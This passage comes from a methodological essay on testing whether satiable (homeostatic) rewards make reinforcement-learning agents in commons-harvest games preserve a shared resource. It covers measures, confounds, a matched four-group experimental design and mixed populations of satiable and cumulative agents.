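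To compare how well agents meet their needs, the experimenter can give cumulative agents the same simulated body as satiable ones. Their energy would rise and fall in the same way but would not affect their reward. The experimenter can then apply the equality formula to the time each agent spends with its needs met, instead of to its total reward. This would show whether a few agents were always full while the rest were always hungry, even if the total harvest was high.

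The comparison should count tags separately because a stock may stay healthy when agents exclude their rivals, as Wu argues, and not because they show restraint. The peace score is a poor substitute for this count because it also depends on how long each time-out lasts. In an episode of 1,000 steps with twelve agents, 100 tags give a peace score of 9.5 if each time-out lasts 25 steps and 7 if it lasts 50.

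None of these measures shows why an agent leaves an apple. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* calls the last apple in a patch "endangered", and the group can harvest forever if nobody eats endangered apples. Each time an agent is next to an endangered apple, an experimenter could record whether it takes the apple and how hungry it is. A hungry agent that leaves the apple is probably showing restraint, whereas a full one may leave it only because it is full. Dougherty and colleagues used a related idea for a reputation score, which fell when an agent ate an apple and rose when it passed one by, with larger changes for isolated apples.

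### What else can differ between the groups

Even with good measures, two groups may behave differently for reasons other than satiation.

The size of the rewards is the easiest difference to overlook. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which policy a learning algorithm finds. In the earlier example of ten apples, the first apple brings 1 point under the fixed reward and 8.76 under the homeostatic one. In Palak's experiment, a healthy animal earned twice as many points per step with the homeostatic reward as with the survival reward, which might have affected how fast it learned. Experimenters can rescale the rewards to vary by similar amounts early in training, then repeat the experiment at several scales to check whether the result holds.

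Since satiable agents sense their own energy, cumulative agents should sense theirs too, even though it doesn't affect their reward. Otherwise, differences in behavior could come from what the agents sense as well as from how they are rewarded.

Death can protect the stock by removing harvesters. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a fishery in which each of five agents needs seven units per round, and an agent that falls short with no savings left drops out permanently. In the harshest condition, the lake can sustain a harvest of only 28 units per round, while the five agents need 35. If one agent drops out, the other four need exactly 28. The lake might then appear well managed, although demand fell only because an agent starved.

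Weakness short of death has a similar effect. In the open-space simulation by Yoshida and Man, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move, and the episode ends if either agent falls below −1. An immobile agent leaves apples it would otherwise eat, and an episode that ends early leaves less time for the stock to collapse.

The way a simulation handles dead agents also affects training. Palak either gave dead animals blank observations for the rest of a training episode or let them reappear at a random free square. Training was significantly faster when they reappeared (p = 0.036 and 0.012 by the same two criteria), a clearer effect than the reward had. The main comparison in a commons should leave death out, and a second one can add it to both groups under the same rules.

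The need has to be close to the resource's regrowth, because the choice of reward may make no difference if regrowth is far above or far below the need. The fishery with five agents is a useful template, because its need stays fixed while the lake's capacity changes. The need is 0.7 times the sustainable harvest in the easiest condition, about 1.1 times the final sustainable harvest in the middle one and 1.25 times in the harshest.

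The groups also have to be the same size. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that agents in Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of the game, did best when there was only one. Several agents could in principle have done at least as well, but larger groups stripped the map. If four agents with satiable rewards outperformed twelve with cumulative rewards, the reason might be that there were fewer of them.

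Both groups also need the same discount factor because, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note, depletion depends on how impatient the agents are. They need the same learning algorithm because *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reproduced the 2017 group's recovery with DQN but not with PPO.

Finally, an agent that has learned little may look restrained. Random play can score well on sustainability, and agents trained on homeostatic tests have sometimes failed to eat at all. After training, it would help to put each agent alone among plentiful apples with its energy set low and measure how fast it eats. An agent that doesn't eat even then is incompetent. It would also help to raise each agent's energy to the set point and check that it eats more slowly, as it should if it has learned to respond to hunger.

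Changing the regrowth rate can reveal a different weakness. When Parreño and colleagues reduced regrowth after training, their ordinary agents nearly emptied the orchard within 200 steps. The researchers suspected that the agents had never learned to spare the last apple, only habits that happened to work at the old rate. Satiable agents should face the same test, because a habit of eating slowly could also fail once apples become scarce.

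### A matched design

A fair experiment could use four groups of agents on the same map. All of them would start at the set point, see their own energy and be unable to die. Their bodies would be the same as in the earlier examples and need about three apples per 100 steps.

| Group | Reward | Limit on the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 1 point per apple | none |
| Cumulative with a harvest cap | 1 point per apple | 3 apples in any 100 steps |
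| Satiable, deficit only | for reducing hunger | none |
| Satiable, two-sided | for moving closer to the set point | none |

The harvest cap is a rule of the simulated world. An agent that has picked three apples in the last 100 steps can walk over more apples but can't pick them. Under the capped reward described earlier, an agent can keep eating but gets no more reward. Counting over the last 100 steps also prevents the rush that might occur if every agent's allowance reset at once.

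Without this second group, the experiment could not separate two explanations for a healthy stock of apples. Satiable agents may preserve apples simply because they eat less, in which case a quota would work as well. Their reward may also make them less eager to fight and race for apples. If the satiable agents and the capped cumulative agents leave similar stocks but the satiable ones tag each other less, the reward does more than limit how much they eat.

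The capped group might also do better than the satiable group. Satiable agents can make up for meals they miss during time-outs, while capped agents can't. Satiable agents may also fail to learn when to stop eating, whereas the simulation stops capped agents automatically.

Of the two satiable groups, only the two-sided one is penalized for exceeding the set point. If only that group preserves the apples, the penalty for excess is the main reason. Running the simulation again with a limit on stored energy would then show whether the deficit-only agents had been eating early to avoid later deficits.

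The experimenter should run all four groups at several rates of regrowth, starting with those that put the aggregate need at 0.7, 1.1 and 1.25 times the maximum sustainable yield. On a grid, that yield is hard to calculate from the rules, but it can be estimated by training a group to maximise its total harvest. The logistic example suggests that the gap between satiable and cumulative agents should be large at 0.7 and small, or only a difference in timing, at 1.25. If the gap stayed just as large when regrowth could not meet the need, something other than satiation would probably be responsible.

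Running every condition with and without tagging would show how much of the result depends on exclusion. With four groups, three rates of regrowth, two algorithms and 20 training runs per condition, this comes to 960 runs. That is a lot, but the grids are small. A first study could use one algorithm and only the lowest and highest rates of regrowth, which would take 320 runs.

Each training run should count as one observation, however many episodes the experimenter records afterwards, because episodes from the same trained group are not independent. Palak followed this rule. With five runs per reward, there are only 252 ways to assign the ten runs to the two rewards, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided test is about 0.008. An experiment this small can detect a very consistent effect but can easily miss a moderate one.

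### One cumulative agent among satiable ones

All agents in these groups have the same reward, but a real commons may contain agents with different rewards. In 2017, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suggested that Perolat and colleagues study what happens when part of the population harvests at a different rate.

Suppose again that r = 0.4 and K = 100. Each satiable agent needs one unit per step, and each cumulative agent takes 6% of the stock. With m cumulative agents that each catch a share e of the stock, the most that the stock can steadily supply to the satiable agents is

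K(r − me)² / (4r)

The table applies this to a group of eight:

| Cumulative agents | Satiable agents | Satiable agents' need | Most the stock can supply them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 | stock settles at 72 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7.2 | stock settles at 50 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.9 | stock collapses |

With one cumulative agent, the stock settles at its most productive level. Regrowth is 10 units, the seven satiable agents take 7, and the cumulative agent takes the remaining 3. Nobody goes hungry, so measures based on needs would show no problem. But the stock can now recover only from losses of up to 15 units, compared with 45 when all eight agents are satiable. A slightly more skilled cumulative agent, catching 7% of the stock per step, would be enough to destroy the resource.

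With two cumulative agents at 6%, the stock falls from 100 to about 15 in 32 steps. The six satiable agents can meet their needs for those 32 steps, then begin to fall short. Because they take only what they need, the stock collapses later, but more of it is left for the two cumulative agents, which cause the collapse.

In the commons game, the satiable agents could defend the apples. Keeping one rival out takes a tag about every 30 steps, so seven agents sharing the work would each have to tag it only once in about 210 steps. But each tag benefits all seven, so if firing carries a penalty, each agent would do better by leaving the work to the others. A mixed experiment could show whether trained agents would learn to share it.

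In Melting Pot, researchers train one set of agents, the focal population, and then test it alongside a background population that it did not train with. Parreño and colleagues found that background agents trained by DeepMind quickly emptied the orchard when they joined the project's own agents, so they removed the background agents from one experiment. A study of satiable rewards should instead add cumulative agents one at a time. It should do this both after training and from the start of training, because satiable agents that train with cumulative ones may learn to grab apples early.

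### Who chooses the rewards

Dougherty and colleagues consider it unrealistic to protect a commons by changing agents' rewards. They doubt that persuading users to harvest more sustainably will solve most real problems of this kind. In their copy of the commons game, they left rewards unchanged and gave ten agents a visible reputation. This slightly reduced tagging but had a negligible effect on total rewards, sustainability and equality.

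The objection is weaker when one designer controls every agent, as in a closed simulation or a fleet of machines owned by one company. That designer can make every reward satiable, and the remaining problems are whether the agents learn the intended behaviour and whether their total need is low enough.

It is much stronger when several designers share a resource. In the example, a designer who switches one agent from a satiable to a cumulative reward raises that agent's harvest from 1 unit to 3 and keeps the gain as long as nobody else switches. If a second designer also switches, that designer gains for a while but then helps to destroy the stock. The designers now face the dilemma that the agents faced, and satiable rewards do not resolve it.

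Measures that don't change the rewards may be more practical in such cases. For example, *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) lets agents observe a signal that already exists in their environment. A harvest cap is a stronger measure because it limits every agent regardless of its reward. In the eight-agent example, a cap of one unit each would limit the total harvest to 8 units even if all the agents had cumulative rewards. Someone would have to monitor and enforce that cap, whereas a satiable agent that has learned its task stops harvesting by itself.
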